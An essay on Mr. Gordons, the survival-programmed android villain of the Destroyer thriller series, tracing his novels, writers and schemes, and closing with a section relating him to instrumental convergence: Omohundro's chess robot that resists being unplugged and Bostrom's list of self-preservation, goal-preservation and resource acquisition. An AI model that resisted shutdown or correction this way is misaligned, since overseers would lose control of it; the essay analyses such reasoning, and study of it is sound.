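# Mr. Gordons, the survival android of the Destroyer novels

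## The Destroyer series and the books with Mr. Gordons

Mr. Gordons is a shape-changing android who appears as a villain in *The Destroyer*, a long series of comic thrillers that the American writers Warren Murphy and Richard Sapir began publishing in 1971. In the novels, NASA created him with one built-in goal, to survive. He can take in matter and machines and rebuild himself from them, an ability called assimilation. He first appears in the eighteenth novel, *Funny Money* (1975), and returns in at least four others.

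Survival is Mr. Gordons's only final goal, meaning the only thing he wants for its own sake. All his other goals are instrumental, meaning he wants them only because they help him survive. Similarly, someone who saves up for a train ticket to see her sister wants the ticket only as a means to the visit, and she has no more use for it if her sister comes to her instead.

### The series

The fashion that made the series possible began in 1969, when Don Pendleton published *War Against the Mafia*, about a Vietnam veteran who fights organised crime on his own. According to Thomas Parker's *Proud to Be Ashamed* in Black Gate, Pendleton's books sold so well that paperbacks about heavily armed vigilantes soon filled the racks of American drugstores. Murphy and Sapir, two New Jersey newspapermen, had already finished a similar novel, *Created, the Destroyer*, in 1963. According to Amazing Stories,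 they had first planned to write about Bernie, a Jewish psychoanalyst in New York who fights crime, but dropped him because he plainly wasn't going to work. Pinnacle Books published *Created, the Destroyer* in June 1971.

Its hero is Remo Williams, an honest policeman from Newark. A secret government organisation called CURE frames him for a murder, fakes his death in the electric chair and turns him into an assassin who officially does not exist. The books strongly hint that John F. Kennedy was the president who set up CURE, after deciding that the country could not defend itself within its own laws. The name refers to the organisation's purpose as a cure and is not an acronym. Its director is Harold W. Smith, a humourless and incorruptible veteran of wartime intelligence. Smith hires Chiun to train Remo. Chiun is an old man from the Korean fishing village of Sinanju, which has supplied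 rulers with assassins since ancient times. Sinanju is also the name of the martial art he teaches, and in the books karate, kung fu and all other martial arts are feeble copies of it.

SF Encyclopedia's *Murphy, Warren* calls the first two Destroyer novels "ponderous imitations of James Bond" and dates the improvement to the third, *Chinese Puzzle* (1972), after which most of the books contain a good deal of satire of American politics and manners. Parker gives a commercial reason for the turn to satire. Murphy and Sapir saw that other writers already dominated the market for grim books, so they decided to parody the genre. Much of the comedy comes from Chiun, who despises Americans, criticises Remo constantly and watches soap operas for six hours a day. In *Brain Drain*, one of the novels with Mr. Gordons, Chiun tells a soap actor that his job is to make sure the US Constitution keeps failing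 in the way it has failed for two hundred years.

Parts of the series have aged badly. In *The Best of The Destroyer (Author's Choice)* (2021), a blogger who first read the series in middle school describes rereading seven of the books. Each one made the blogger laugh out loud at least once and cringe several times at dated ideas, sexism and ethnic caricature. Two contain rape scenes, which the blogger calls "pretty repulsive". Parker, who is fonder of the series, notes that the racially and sexually abusive lines nearly always go to the villains, but concedes that some readers will find the 1970s books unacceptable.

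The comic tone matters to anyone using Mr. Gordons as an example. The same blogger calls him "a cluelessly deadpan robot", which is primarily a comic role. Murphy and Sapir were not trying to predict how a real machine would behave. The blogger also suggests that Mr. Gordons may have inspired *The Terminator*, the 1984 film about a killer android, but the post's only evidence is that the novels came first, so this is best treated as a guess.

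### Why a returning villain is unusual

Fanlore's *The Destroyer (fandom)*, an entry in a wiki about fan communities, describes the formula of the books. The opening chapter usually shows the villain killing somebody. The next chapter begins with the words "His name was Remo and" and generally shows Remo killing somebody else or training under Chiun. Smith then gives the pair a problem, they investigate, and more people die, usually including the villain. Remo and Chiun also kill witnesses who learn enough to endanger the secret of CURE, and occasionally people who have only annoyed them.

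The villains also stand little chance in a fight. The feats of Sinanju grew less believable with every book. *Amazing Stories* notes that a master can climb a thirty-storey glass-walled tower with his bare hands and then float down from the top, and that Chiun destroys a thirty-ton tank with his hands and one sharp fingernail. According to SF Encyclopedia, Remo can even pass his body through solid matter. Murphy and Sapir set Remo and Chiun against a geologist who could cause earthquakes, corrupt union leaders and terrorists bent on destroying the American meat industry. Parker lists such threats and says that Remo and Chiun dispatch them all, but he wrongly includes the android of *Funny Money*, who returns four books later.

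Fanlore calls Mr. Gordons the "main exception" to the rule that villains die, and describes him as a robot that wants to remove any threat to its survival. Chiun's treacherous nephew Nuihc also returns, as do Nuihc's pupil Jeremiah Purcell and Friend, an artificial intelligence whose only aim is to make as much money as possible. But only Mr. Gordons's returns follow directly from his nature. Readers came to expect them. In a Goodreads review of *Sole Survivor*, the fourth of the books, Gilbert Stack takes it for granted that the heroes will win, and finds the suspense in "how will Mr. Gordons escape to trouble them another day".

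Mr. Gordons's repeated returns are weak evidence that his goal of survival makes him formidable. Series writers have their own reasons for keeping a good villain alive, and a character who exists to survive gives them a ready excuse. It is better to look at what he does to survive and whether it makes sense given that goal.

### The novels and who wrote them

Mr. Gordons certainly appears in five novels. Little, Brown, which reissued *Funny Money* as an e-book in 2014, opens its description by asking who this Mr Gordons is. The publisher's description in Open Library's *Brain Drain* entry presents him as an old enemy and ends by matching Sinanju, the irresistible force, against Mr. Gordons, the indestructible object. Steve (2014), in *Archived Review*, gave *Dying Space* a C minus, though he laughed a lot. He seems not to have met the android before, but he gathered that Mr. Gordons had "been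 around before" and was sure to be around again. Goodreads' description of *Sole Survivor* and Margins' description of *Survival Course*, the last of the five, also name him.

| Number | Novel | Year | Actual writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | *Funny Money* | 1975 | Warren Murphy and Richard Sapir |
| 22 | *Brain Drain* | 1976 | Warren Murphy and Richard Sapir |
| 47 | *Dying Space* | 1982 | Molly Cochran |
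| 72 | *Sole Survivor* | 1988 | Warren Murphy and Will Murray |
| 82 | *Survival Course* | 1990 | Will Murray |

No early appearance seems to be missing, since another reader on Goodreads counts *Sole Survivor* as the heroes' fourth encounter with the android, which agrees with the table. The publisher also seems to have thought well of the first two books. In the mid-1980s a handful of the novels were reissued under the label "Author's Choice", and the blogger could identify six of them, including *Funny Money* and *Brain Drain*.

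The credits are a poor guide to who wrote which book. Murphy and Sapir each wrote part of nearly every novel up to number 24. Relations between them then grew tense, Sapir withdrew in the late 1970s, and Murphy began to bring in ghostwriters, but the books still appeared under the founders' names. Sapir came back in the mid-1980s and died in 1987, yet the index of Locus, the science fiction trade magazine, lists *Sole Survivor* (1988) and a Destroyer novel from 1996 as by Murphy with Sapir.

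Despite these credits, SF Encyclopedia attributes *Dying Space* to Molly Cochran alone. Spy Guys and Gals, a site about spy fiction, also lists the book under her name. Cochran was married to Murphy and wrote a run of the novels in the early 1980s. *Amazing Stories* reports that Murphy usually rewrote his ghostwriters' books to suit himself but apparently left most of Cochran's alone. If that holds for *Dying Space*, its Mr. Gordons is Cochran's own version of a character two other people had invented.

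The year of *Dying Space* is slightly uncertain. SF Encyclopedia lists 1981, while Steve gives January 1982 and Spy Guys and Gals lists 1982. Both dates are probably right, since publishers often put paperbacks on sale shortly before the month printed in them. Locus records two later Destroyer novels dated January that came out the previous December.

The encyclopedia credits *Sole Survivor* to Murphy and Will Murray. Murray, an enthusiast for the pulp heroes of the 1930s, had already worked on several of the books. He took over the series with number 74, so he wrote *Survival Course* alone. He left after number 107, although SF Encyclopedia's *Murray, Will* entry still credits him with every volume from 74 "to date". *Amazing Stories* credits number 88 to Ric Meyers and James Mullaney instead. Two other writers filled in for three novels, which Murphy disliked so much that he urged readers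 not to count them as part of the series. Mullaney then wrote numbers 111 to 131.

Two more novels from these later years probably feature Mr. Gordons, although the publishers' descriptions don't name him. In Murray's *Unite and Conquer* (number 102, 1996), the central giant figure may be an Aztec god or "an android out for revenge". Locus's summary leaves this open, and Hachette UK's description mentions only an "unhuman mind". The case for Mullaney's *The Wrong Stuff* (number 125, 2001) is stronger. Hachette Australia's description says that an old enemy returns who can change back into "his ugly old android self", and that NASA is involved again. This enemy is very likely Mr. Gordons, the only android among the series' well-known villains. If both books are included, he appears in novels by five writers between 1975 and 2001, so a change of author may explain differences in his behaviour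 from one novel to the next.

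## Funny Money and Brain Drain: the machine and its one goal

In both *Funny Money* (1975) and *Brain Drain* (1976), Mr. Gordons's final goal is survival, and he thinks he needs creativity to achieve it. But in the first book he tries to make a deal with the US government, while in the second he murders artists and takes their brains. Murphy and Sapir wrote both books, so a change of authors cannot explain the difference.

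### Who built him and why

Dr. Vanessa Carlton, who runs a space research laboratory for NASA, made the android. Scott Whiteside, who summarised the first twenty-one novels for the Carolina Fan Federation's *Vertigo* in January 1976, describes her as an alcoholic. Her assistants have names like Seagrams, Daniels and Smirnoff, and one Goodreads reviewer finds it odd that so many characters share their names with brands of liquor. Mr. Gordons's name is surely part of the same joke, since Gordon's is a brand of gin.

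Carlton's laboratory develops technology for unmanned space flights. According to Bryan457, another reviewer on Goodreads, she created the android while working on spaceship components and gave him a program "to survive at all costs". He seems to have come out of NASA's general work on unmanned flight, and there is no sign that she built him for a particular mission.

Neither Whiteside nor Bryan457 explains why Carlton chose survival as the goal, but the setting suggests a sensible reason. Nobody can repair a spacecraft far from earth, and even advice reaches it late. A radio signal takes about three to twenty-two minutes to reach Mars, depending on where the planets are, so a craft in trouble there has to handle the problem itself. On a real mission, though, the craft would survive in order to do something else, such as take photographs or collect soil. Carlton's android is instructed to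 survive but isn't given any further purpose.

He then escapes. Bryan457 gives no motive, but a machine whose only goal is survival has an obvious reason to leave a laboratory where people can switch it off or take it apart.

The blurb on Fantastic Fiction's *Funny Money* page instead describes Carlton as the blackmailer and Mr. Gordons as her "unstoppable sidekick". The blurb is probably misleading, since Whiteside and Bryan457 had both read the book and both describe the android making his own decisions. If he were only a sidekick, his crimes would tell us about Carlton's goals and very little about his own.

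### From survival to counterfeit money

Mr. Gordons knows that he lacks creativity and, as Whiteside tells it, decides that he must become more creative to guarantee his own safety. His reasoning is sound, because a machine can prepare for the dangers its designers thought of, but sooner or later it will meet one they didn't.

NASA owns a computer program that has what Mr. Gordons lacks. FictionDB's *Funny Money* entry describes the program, which was made for unmanned flights, as so complex that it "approaches human creativity", yet almost useless within a million miles of earth. The blurb presents it as a mystery who could want such a thing. Mr. Gordons could, because he cannot improvise. People on earth have little use for the program because they can already do what it does.

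To get the program, Mr. Gordons makes counterfeit money. Perfect copies of banknotes start arriving in the post at the San Diego branch of the Secret Service, the agency that investigates counterfeiting. According to Hachette Australia's *Funny Money* page, he threatens to flood the economy with them unless he receives the program. In FictionDB's blurb, he offers to pay for it with the printing plates. Both describe parts of the same deal, since the government would want the plates only because he had been using them to threaten it.

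If billions of counterfeit dollars go into circulation while the supply of goods stays the same, prices rise. Once people know that nobody can tell a counterfeit note from a real one, they also have a reason to refuse cash altogether.

His plan can be set out as a chain in which each step serves the one before it:

1. He wants to survive.
2. To survive dangers that nobody has foreseen, he needs creativity.
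3. To become creative, he needs NASA's program.
4. To get the program, he needs something that the government wants very badly.
5. So he prints money good enough to wreck the economy, and offers to stop.

Only the first step is a final goal. The rest are means to it, and he would drop any of them if he found a better route. Mr. Gordons has no wish to ruin anybody, so Thomas Parker's summary in Black Gate is slightly wrong to describe an android "determined to counterfeit the economy into a coma". If the government handed over the program on the first day, he would have no reason to print another note.

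That makes him easy to bargain with in one respect. He has a single, clear demand, and neither pride nor greed will lead him to raise it halfway through the negotiation. Offering him anything that doesn't help him survive would be pointless. But he is hard to trust, because he would keep a promise only as long as keeping it helped him. He could presumably make new plates after giving up the old ones, and would have every reason to do so the next time he needed something from the government.

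### What he can copy and what he can't invent

Whiteside writes that the counterfeit notes all carry the same serial number, and that experts have no other way of recognising them as fakes. This looks like the mistake of an uncreative machine, which copies the whole banknote, including the one part that is supposed to be different every time. But it could also be deliberate. A blackmailer who sends flawless forgeries to the Secret Service needs the agency to realise that they are forgeries, and a repeated serial number shows this. In either case, Mr. Gordons's talent is for copying, and John Grace, reviewing the novel on Goodreads, credits it with predicting 3D printing.

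He uses the same talent to disguise himself, copying people as well as banknotes. Whiteside explains that Remo almost dies in their first fight in *Funny Money* because he thinks he is facing a human being who moves wrong. Gilbert Stack adds in his Goodreads review that the android frightens even Chiun, which very few enemies in the series do.

Assimilation is the more important power for a machine whose goal is survival. The clearest example comes later, in *Sole Survivor*, where, according to Stack's Goodreads review, the android makes contact with a Russian space shuttle in orbit and takes it over. In *Funny Money*, his ability to repair himself matters more. Chiun nearly dies in the last fight but destroys him in the backblast of a rocket engine. However, Whiteside reports that enough of the machine survives to reconstruct itself and suggests that it might return.

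Remo and Chiun are used to opponents who die when a vital part fails. Mr. Gordons seems able to replace any of his parts, so to defeat him they would have to destroy nearly all of him and confirm that they had done so.

### Collecting brains

*Brain Drain* opens with a multiple murder in which, as Stack writes on Goodreads, the killer has done terrible things to the victims' bodies. More deaths follow among artists, composers and writers. Mr. Gordons is killing because he still wants creativity and has started looking for it in people. Bookshare's *Brain Drain (Destroyer #22)* entry describes him as stockpiling brains to extract the ability he lacks.

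The plan is gruesome, but it makes sense from his point of view. When he takes in a machine, he gains its abilities, and in *Funny Money* creativity was a program that one computer could in principle pass to another. If creativity is a component that artists have, the obvious way to get it is to open up an artist and remove it.

Mr. Gordons correctly connects creativity with the brain, but he misunderstands what creativity is and how to get it. A composer's skill depends on the pattern of connections between billions of living cells, shaped by years of practice. A brain starts to lose that pattern within minutes of losing its blood supply, so collecting dead brains can't give him the creativity they once supported.

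Stack sees another irony in that Mr. Gordons shows real creativity in his attacks on the two heroes, although none of the characters will admit it. The attack on Harold Smith, the director of CURE, is a good example. According to Hachette Australia, a piece of contemporary art explodes in a public park and nearly kills Smith. Bryan457, also on Goodreads, writes that the android then booby-traps Smith's hospital room to get rid of Remo and Chiun. Whether or not Mr. Gordons meant Smith to survive, he worked out that the two men would come to Smith's bedside and set his trap there.

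Most of us would call a person who devised a bomb disguised as a sculpture inventive, if also horrible. Mr. Gordons may mean something narrower by creativity, such as the ability to write a symphony, but that wouldn't make him any safer. He needs to be able to find new ways out of new dangers, and he already seems fairly good at that. If Stack is right, Mr. Gordons is killing people for something he partly has already.

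After the trap he goes to Hollywood, where he expects to find many creative people. Another Goodreads reviewer mentions a new ally there who offers him creative powers. Remo and Chiun follow, and one reader recalls them realising that they have to make the android come to them. This is a sensible plan because his one goal is survival. He believes that he isn't safe while they are alive, so they can count on him to turn up. They appear to be rid of him by the end of the book, although Stack found it hard to imagine that the threat was really over.

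### The refusal to share the earth

The paperback of Murphy and Sapir's *Brain Drain* carries a short extract at the front. In it, Mr. Gordons has taken the form of a nurse, presumably at the hospital where Smith is being treated, and has announced that he wants to destroy Chiun and Remo. When Chiun asks why, the nurse answers that they are a danger to him as long as they live. Chiun suggests that they can share the earth, and the nurse replies, "I am not here to share the earth. I am here to survive." The nurse then describes the two men as part of a force that has lasted for centuries, and the only one he has to destroy.

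It is a good line but an incomplete answer. Chiun was proposing a truce, not claiming that sharing the earth was the android's purpose, and a truce could be an excellent way to survive. Plenty of people who care mostly about their own safety live in peace with neighbours who could hurt them. To turn the offer down, Mr. Gordons must also believe that he would be in more danger living at peace with the two men than trying to kill them.

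The remark about centuries is part of the argument. Mr. Gordons doesn't age as people do, but he can't simply hide until Chiun, who is about eighty, dies. Each Master of Sinanju trains a successor, and Chiun has already trained Remo. A small danger that never goes away also matters more the longer the android expects to live. If a truce left him with a one percent chance of being destroyed by Sinanju each year, an eighty-year-old man in his place might accept the risk. Over five hundred years, however, the chance that he would be destroyed at some point is more than 99 percent.

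He also has good reasons to doubt the offer. Chiun has already put him in the path of a rocket engine. Chiun and Remo work for Smith, who could order them to attack again whatever Chiun promised. Mr. Gordons can't offer much in return, because Chiun would have to trust a machine that breaks agreements once they stop being useful. But attacking them is also a gamble, because they won last time.

A less flattering reading is that the android's reply is another symptom of the lack of creativity he has been killing people to cure. Chiun offers an option outside the android's plan, and the android rejects it at once without asking about terms, such as Chiun leaving the country or handing over a hostage. A more creative machine might have tried to work out what sort of peace would make it safe. The extract is too short to settle which reading is better, and both could be true, since he could have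 decent reasons for distrusting Chiun and still be bad at thinking of alternatives.

The claim that Sinanju is the only force he must destroy implies that Mr. Gordons has no quarrel with humanity. He hunts Remo and Chiun because he thinks they could kill him, and he kills artists because he has a use for their brains. A person who stayed out of his way and had nothing he wanted would probably be safe. Fanlore's line about removing threats is accurate for Remo and Chiun, but most of the victims in *Brain Drain* never threatened him and died because they had something he wanted.

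### When he bargains and when he kills

Together, the two books show fairly clearly when Mr. Gordons is dangerous. In *Funny Money*, the government controls a program he needs, and he offers it a trade. The artists in *Brain Drain* also have something he needs, but they can't hand it over and are too weak to stop him from taking it, so he has no reason to negotiate with them. Chiun and Remo are strong enough to be worth negotiating with, but he wants them to be unable to hurt him, and he doesn't believe that is possible while they are alive.

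His treatment of people therefore depends on their situation and hardly at all on his mood, and it can change within a single book. According to a Goodreads review of *Funny Money*, Mr. Gordons recognises Remo and Chiun as a significant threat to his survival and sets out to eliminate them, so he is offering the government a deal while trying to kill the men it has sent. He may also have learned from that book, where his attempt to bargain for creativity left him behind a rocket, because in the next one he takes it without bargaining.

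The same indifference explains his manners. As the nurse, he answers Chiun's questions directly and explains his reasons without any sign of anger. A human assassin in that disguise would probably have lied, or at least kept quiet. His openness is partly a thriller convention, because villains have to explain their plans to somebody, but it suits him. He isn't ashamed of wanting Chiun dead and gets no pleasure from it, so he has little to hide except his position, which he has already given away. One Goodreads reader jokes that he likes to make friends as well as money, but his politeness doesn't mean anyone is safe with him.

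### What the novels play for laughs

*The Best of The Destroyer (Author's Choice)* points out that this deadpan manner is also the main joke about him. The comedy comes from hearing a plan for murder in the tone of somebody reading out a train timetable. Murphy and Sapir also use him for satire. Whiteside calls him their explanation for inflation, which was a timely joke in early 1975, when American prices had just risen by about 12 percent in a year.

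*Brain Drain* satirizes Hollywood. The android goes to the film industry in search of human creativity, and Bookshare's description jokingly calls the place the "top brain centre". The heroes are easily distracted there too. An agent wants to launch Remo on a new career, and Chiun is starstruck when he meets Rad Rex, his favourite soap opera actor. Chiun understands American life little better than the android does. In *Funny Money* he mistakes the televised Watergate hearings for an ordinary programme about a fat man who asks questions.

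The best of these jokes is at Smith's expense. Stack points out that Smith, who has no creativity either, is the person most in sync with Mr. Gordons. Smith runs an organisation that frames and kills people to keep the country going, and he understands Mr. Gordons, a machine that kills people to survive, better than either of his assassins does.

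## The later novels, 1982 to 2001

The android's remains ended up on a garbage dump in California after *Brain Drain*. Molly Cochran brought him back six years later in *Dying Space* (1982). She and the writers after her each had to decide what a machine whose only goal is survival would do next. In their books he befriends a scientist, steals a Soviet space shuttle and impersonates the Vice President of the United States. Most of this behaviour fits his goal, though some of it does so only on a generous reading.

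### Dying Space

Dr. Frances Payton-Holmes is an astrophysicist at UCLA with, in Steve's words, "a yen for booze and Italian soccer teams". She has built a computer, the LC-111, that can seize control of any satellite. A Russian spy breaks into her laboratory to steal it but can't walk out with it in plain sight, so he leaves it beside the trash and plans to collect it the next day. The garbage truck comes early and takes the computer to the dump where the android's remains are lying. The remains assimilate it, which revives Mr. Gordons.

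Mr. Gordons owes this return to luck, because assimilation helps him only when something useful is within reach. If the truck had come on time, he might still be in the dump.

He also acquires a new face. According to Hachette's *Dying Space* page, a Californian garbage man is found skinned alive, and then the same man begins appearing with a prominent woman scientist. A disguise makes sense for a machine that Remo and Chiun have already destroyed twice, but leaving the body where people could find it was careless, since a skinned corpse is likely to attract the pair's attention.

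His memory has gaps, but he knows where the LC-111 came from, so he goes to find Payton-Holmes. He still believes he needs creativity to defeat Remo and Chiun, and he wants her to program it into him. This is a much better plan than stockpiling the brains of artists, because Payton-Holmes builds advanced computers and artists can't transfer their creativity to someone else. But it carries a new risk, because anyone who can add creativity to his program could also add a way to shut him down.

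The android and the professor then become friends, and one reader thought the book would make people wonder whether the killer robot might turn into a hero. The obvious explanation is that her friendship is useful to him. She may be the only person who can repair his memory, she will presumably work harder for somebody she likes, and he loses nothing by being pleasant to her. He keeps hunting Remo, so he hasn't become gentle in general. He would show that he cared about her for her own sake only if he did something for her that made him less safe. Cochran's plot has room for such an act. The Russians plan to infect the moon with a space virus that would endanger people but hardly an android, so survival alone would give him little reason to help stop them.

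Remo and Chiun think the computer has gone to Russia and follow it to Moscow, where they are put in a Soviet prison. Mr. Gordons and the professor go to Moscow too. By the end the android is heading into space, and Remo believes he is rid of him for good.

Space is a poor prison for Mr. Gordons, who came from a laboratory that worked on unmanned space flight and needs neither air nor food. If he had wanted only to be out of Chiun's reach, his exile would have been a success.

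### Sole Survivor

Mr. Gordons nevertheless returns in *Sole Survivor* (1988), by Murphy and Will Murray. At the start of the novel, he assimilates a Russian shuttle in orbit, kills its crew and brings it down in the United States. The real Soviet shuttle, Buran, made its only orbital flight that November, seven months after the novel came out, and carried no crew.

Mr. Gordons has a reason to leave orbit, because he is not safe there. At the height where shuttles fly, thin air slows anything in orbit until it falls and burns up, often within a few years. The only things he can assimilate there are those people send up. A shuttle has a heat shield and can take him home, so a survival machine would certainly take one. He had no use for the crew, who would have tried to stop him.

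The shuttle carries a weapon called the Sword of Damocles, which silently sterilises people and could sterilise the whole American population. According to the Goodreads blurb, the android has come back "to wreak revenge on those who had sent it there". Wanting revenge for its own sake would be a real change in his character, because he would accept extra danger to hurt Remo rather than act only to survive.

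There is little evidence that Mr. Gordons wants revenge. The synopsis on Blackwell's site mentions the android and the weapon but no grudge. Gilbert Stack's Goodreads review doesn't mention one either, and still calls him "the survival machine". Killing the people who sent him into space would also make him safer, since they might do it again or do something worse. A blurb writer could easily describe his hunt for Remo as revenge. Survival is the better explanation until he puts himself in danger merely to settle a score.

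The Sword of Damocles' use to him is less clear. He came across it by chance when he met the shuttle the Russians had put it on. He could use it for blackmail, as with the counterfeit money in *Funny Money*. But a silent weapon is awkward for blackmail, because the government would need proof that it worked, and the birth rate wouldn't fall for nine months.

The other use would be to set it off and sterilise America. Mr. Gordons could wait a century for the population to die out, leaving no descendants to hunt him. The novel's title would suit that plan. But it would be a clumsy defence against Sinanju, because Remo would be as dangerous as before and the Korean village that trains the Masters would be untouched. Mr. Gordons also depends on people to build the machines he assimilates. He would gain from a childless world only if he feared ordinary people more than he needed them, but in *Brain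 Drain* he told Chiun that Sinanju was the only force he had to destroy.

Mr. Gordons hides better here than in *Brain Drain*, where he told Chiun to his face that he meant to kill him. For most of the book, Remo and Chiun don't know that he is behind their trouble. They think the problem is a missing shuttle and an angry Soviet government, which has sent its top spy, Anna Chutesov, to recover the weapon. Another Goodreads reader notes that only one of Anna and the android survives, and finds it easy to guess which. Mr. Gordons returned two years later.

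### Survival Course

In Murray's *Survival Course* (1990), Air Force One has crashed with no apparent survivors, and Mr. Gordons is passing as the Vice President. According to Margins, he is in "full rescue mode" and leaves a trail of destruction to the Aztec pyramids. This description may be unreliable, since it puts the crash in South America, although the Aztecs built their pyramids in Mexico, and calls Chiun "China".

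The disguise protects Mr. Gordons well. As Vice President he has armed bodyguards, and nobody suggests dismantling him to study how he works. Remo and Chiun can't easily attack him either, because they work for a secret arm of the government he helps to lead.

The rescue makes less sense, because Mr. Gordons ought to want the President dead. The Vice President would then take office and could presumably shut down CURE, which an earlier president set up, leaving the android's two enemies without an employer. He might be searching only to keep up appearances, since a Vice President who stayed at home would look suspicious, or he might want a hostage to exchange for something.

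If Mr. Gordons wants the office, I would guess his most likely motive is to make sure that an apparent death is real, since he has survived enough of his own to know that they prove little. The trail of destruction still works against him on any of these readings, because a Vice President who causes so much destruction will not pass as human for long.

### Unite and Conquer and The Wrong Stuff

The evidence for the two later appearances is circumstantial. In Murray's *Unite and Conquer* (1996), an earthquake devastates Mexico and the old gods walk again, while a mysterious mind, as Hachette UK's description has it, unites Indian tribes into a guerrilla army. The best clue to the mind's identity is the setting, because Murray had sent the android to the Aztec pyramids six years earlier and any surviving pieces of him would probably be in Mexico. If the mind does belong to Mr. Gordons, the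 army gives him allies against Remo and Chiun, whom he had fought more or less alone since 1975.

In James Mullaney's *The Wrong Stuff* (2001), an android that is almost certainly Mr. Gordons takes the form of a mechanical spider. According to Hachette's blurb, the spider goes on a rampage in Florida, and the unstable head of NASA adopts it as his own project. This would give the damaged machine access to engineers, money and spare parts. Hachette also hints that the spider robs armoured cars, which is odd for a machine that once printed perfect banknotes. Mullaney may have forgotten that ability, or the android may have lost it.

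The same blurb describes destroying Remo as his "true mission." In *Brain Drain*, killing Remo was only a means of staying alive. If Mullaney meant the phrase literally, he changed the android's final goal. But blurbs are imprecise about such things, and an android that has spent 25 years trying to kill Remo would behave much the same with either goal.

### What the writers kept and changed

Every writer known to have used Mr. Gordons kept his ability to change shape and his enmity with Remo and Chiun, but changed his schemes. The search for creativity drives the first three books and then disappears from the descriptions of the later ones. His schemes also become more political. Cochran's android looks for a good programmer, but by 1990 he is one death away from the presidency.

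A writer could give Mr. Gordons a new scheme in every book without changing his final goal, because almost anything can be useful for staying alive. Cochran's friendship is the boldest change, but it seems to have had little lasting effect, since Mr. Gordons begins the next novel by killing a shuttle crew.

### Why the goal suits a series

Survival is also a goal Mr. Gordons can never finish, so the next writer doesn't have to invent a reason for him to start again. A thief, by contrast, can retire once he has the gold, and an avenger needs a new goal once his enemy is dead.

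Mr. Gordons's body also lets him return without making the heroes look incompetent, which is the other problem with returning villains. Remo and Chiun can blow him up, take him apart or send him into space, and each time they have really won, but he needs only a few working parts to return in a sequel. Readers already know that the heroes will win, so they can spend the last chapters looking for the part that survives.

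Mr. Gordons looks foolish in the later novels because he has to keep attacking Remo and Chiun, and they are the heroes, so he keeps losing. After *Brain Drain*, attacking them again still made some sense, because even a small danger adds up over centuries and two defeats don't prove that a third attempt will fail. By 1990 that reasoning is much weaker. A machine that cared only about survival might have hidden at the bottom of the sea until the Masters of Sinanju forgot about it. That would have been sensible, but it would also have ended his part in the series, so the needs of the series explain his continued attacks at least as well as his program does.

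### What readers thought

Readers disagree about whether he was worth bringing back. One complained that *Dying Space* was barely a Destroyer book, because nearly all of it followed the android and there was too little of Remo and Chiun bickering. Another felt that he pushed the series too far into science fiction, though he was not the only cause, since SF Encyclopedia describes some of the novels as close to space opera. But a Goodreads reviewer of *Funny Money* is not surprised that he became a fan favourite, and a Goodreads reader ranks *Sole Survivor* among the better stories in the series.

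Readers rated the three novels almost equally. *Dying Space* averages 3.8 out of 5 from about 200 readers, *Sole Survivor* averages 3.9 on Goodreads, and *Survival Course* averages 3.8 on Margins. The change from Cochran to Murray therefore made little difference to how much people enjoyed the books, although anyone who reaches number 47 in a series probably already likes it.

Steve, who reviewed the book on the crime fiction blog Mystery File, had not read the series in order and reckoned he had read about one book in seventeen. He supposed the series must have hills and valleys, thought *Dying Space* was a valley, and gave it a C minus. Apart from the professor, the computer, the robot and the moon, he wrote, "nothing much seems to happen". He did laugh, as he said he was supposed to. He put a spoiler warning before revealing that Mr. Gordons escapes, though most regular readers would probably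 have expected it.

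## Survival as a final goal and as a means

Mr. Gordons tries to survive because Dr. Carlton programmed him to. Some researchers expect capable machines to try to survive even if their makers don't program them to, because a machine can't achieve its goals if it no longer exists. This is part of a general thesis called instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with very different final goals would share some instrumental goals, such as staying in existence and gaining resources. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of Mr. Gordons with this argument.

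### How other goals lead to survival

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a talk he gave in March 2008, starts with a robot that wants only to play chess. Unless its designers are very careful, he says, it will resist anyone who tries to unplug it, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources, like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". His reason for expecting resistance takes four steps:

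1. The robot takes whatever actions are most likely to achieve its goal.
2. Its goal is to play chess.
3. If somebody switches it off, it will play no more chess.
4. So it will try to stop anybody from switching it off.

Omohundro's argument doesn't assume that a machine fears death. It depends mostly on the first step, because a program that only works out good moves on request never compares a future in which it is on with one in which it is off. Omohundro is talking about machines that do make such comparisons. In the abstract of the paper behind the talk, *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), he calls the resulting tendencies "drives" and says they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". His claim is therefore about what happens by default, and it allows that designers could prevent it.

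The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, states the conditions more exactly. The agent's final goal must concern the future, and the agent must be able to improve the chances of achieving it by still being there. It then has a reason to stay in existence, and the more intelligent it is, the more likely it is to notice that reason. Bostrom's list of goals that would help with almost any final goal has five items:

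- self-preservation
- keeping its final goals unchanged, since a later self with other goals would stop working for the present ones
- better thinking
- better technology
- more resources

Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. He points out that most people have good reasons to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. Similarly, the chess robot would have reasons to survive without feeling an urge to.

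### Which items Mr. Gordons illustrates

Survival is Mr. Gordons's only final goal, so he can't show how other goals lead to it. Carlton wanted a machine that would survive, and got one. The chess robot's makers only wanted it to play chess, and its resistance to being unplugged was an unwelcome result. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) describes the worrying case as behaviour that looks like self-preservation and appears as a side effect of pursuing ordinary goals, without anyone designing it in. The novels would illustrate this argument much better if NASA had built an android to collect moon rocks and it had fled the laboratory to keep collecting them.

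He can still illustrate the other four items, since they are means for him just as they are for the chess robot. Better thinking is the closest match, because he tries to trade for creativity and then kills for it. Bostrom adds that an agent may not bother to improve its mind if doing so takes too many resources or if it has no further use for the improvement. His example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself and then digests part of its own brain. Mr. Gordons still has a use for a better mind, because Remo and Chiun keep turning up.

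Assimilation gives Mr. Gordons both technology and resources. When he takes over a space shuttle, he gains a better machine and more matter to build with. The counterfeit money is a less obvious resource, since he uses it only as a threat. Bostrom also expects such an agent to eliminate potential threats if it can. The hunt for Remo and Chiun fits this expectation, which might also explain the android's interest in a weapon that could sterilise America.

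Mr. Gordons fits the drive to keep one's goal unchanged least well. A machine that wants to survive has a reason to protect that wish, since a later self that no longer cared might let itself be destroyed. Omohundro therefore expects machines to study themselves in detail before changing themselves, to avoid altering their goals by accident. In *Dying Space*, Mr. Gordons instead asks a scientist who likes to drink to make the changes for him.

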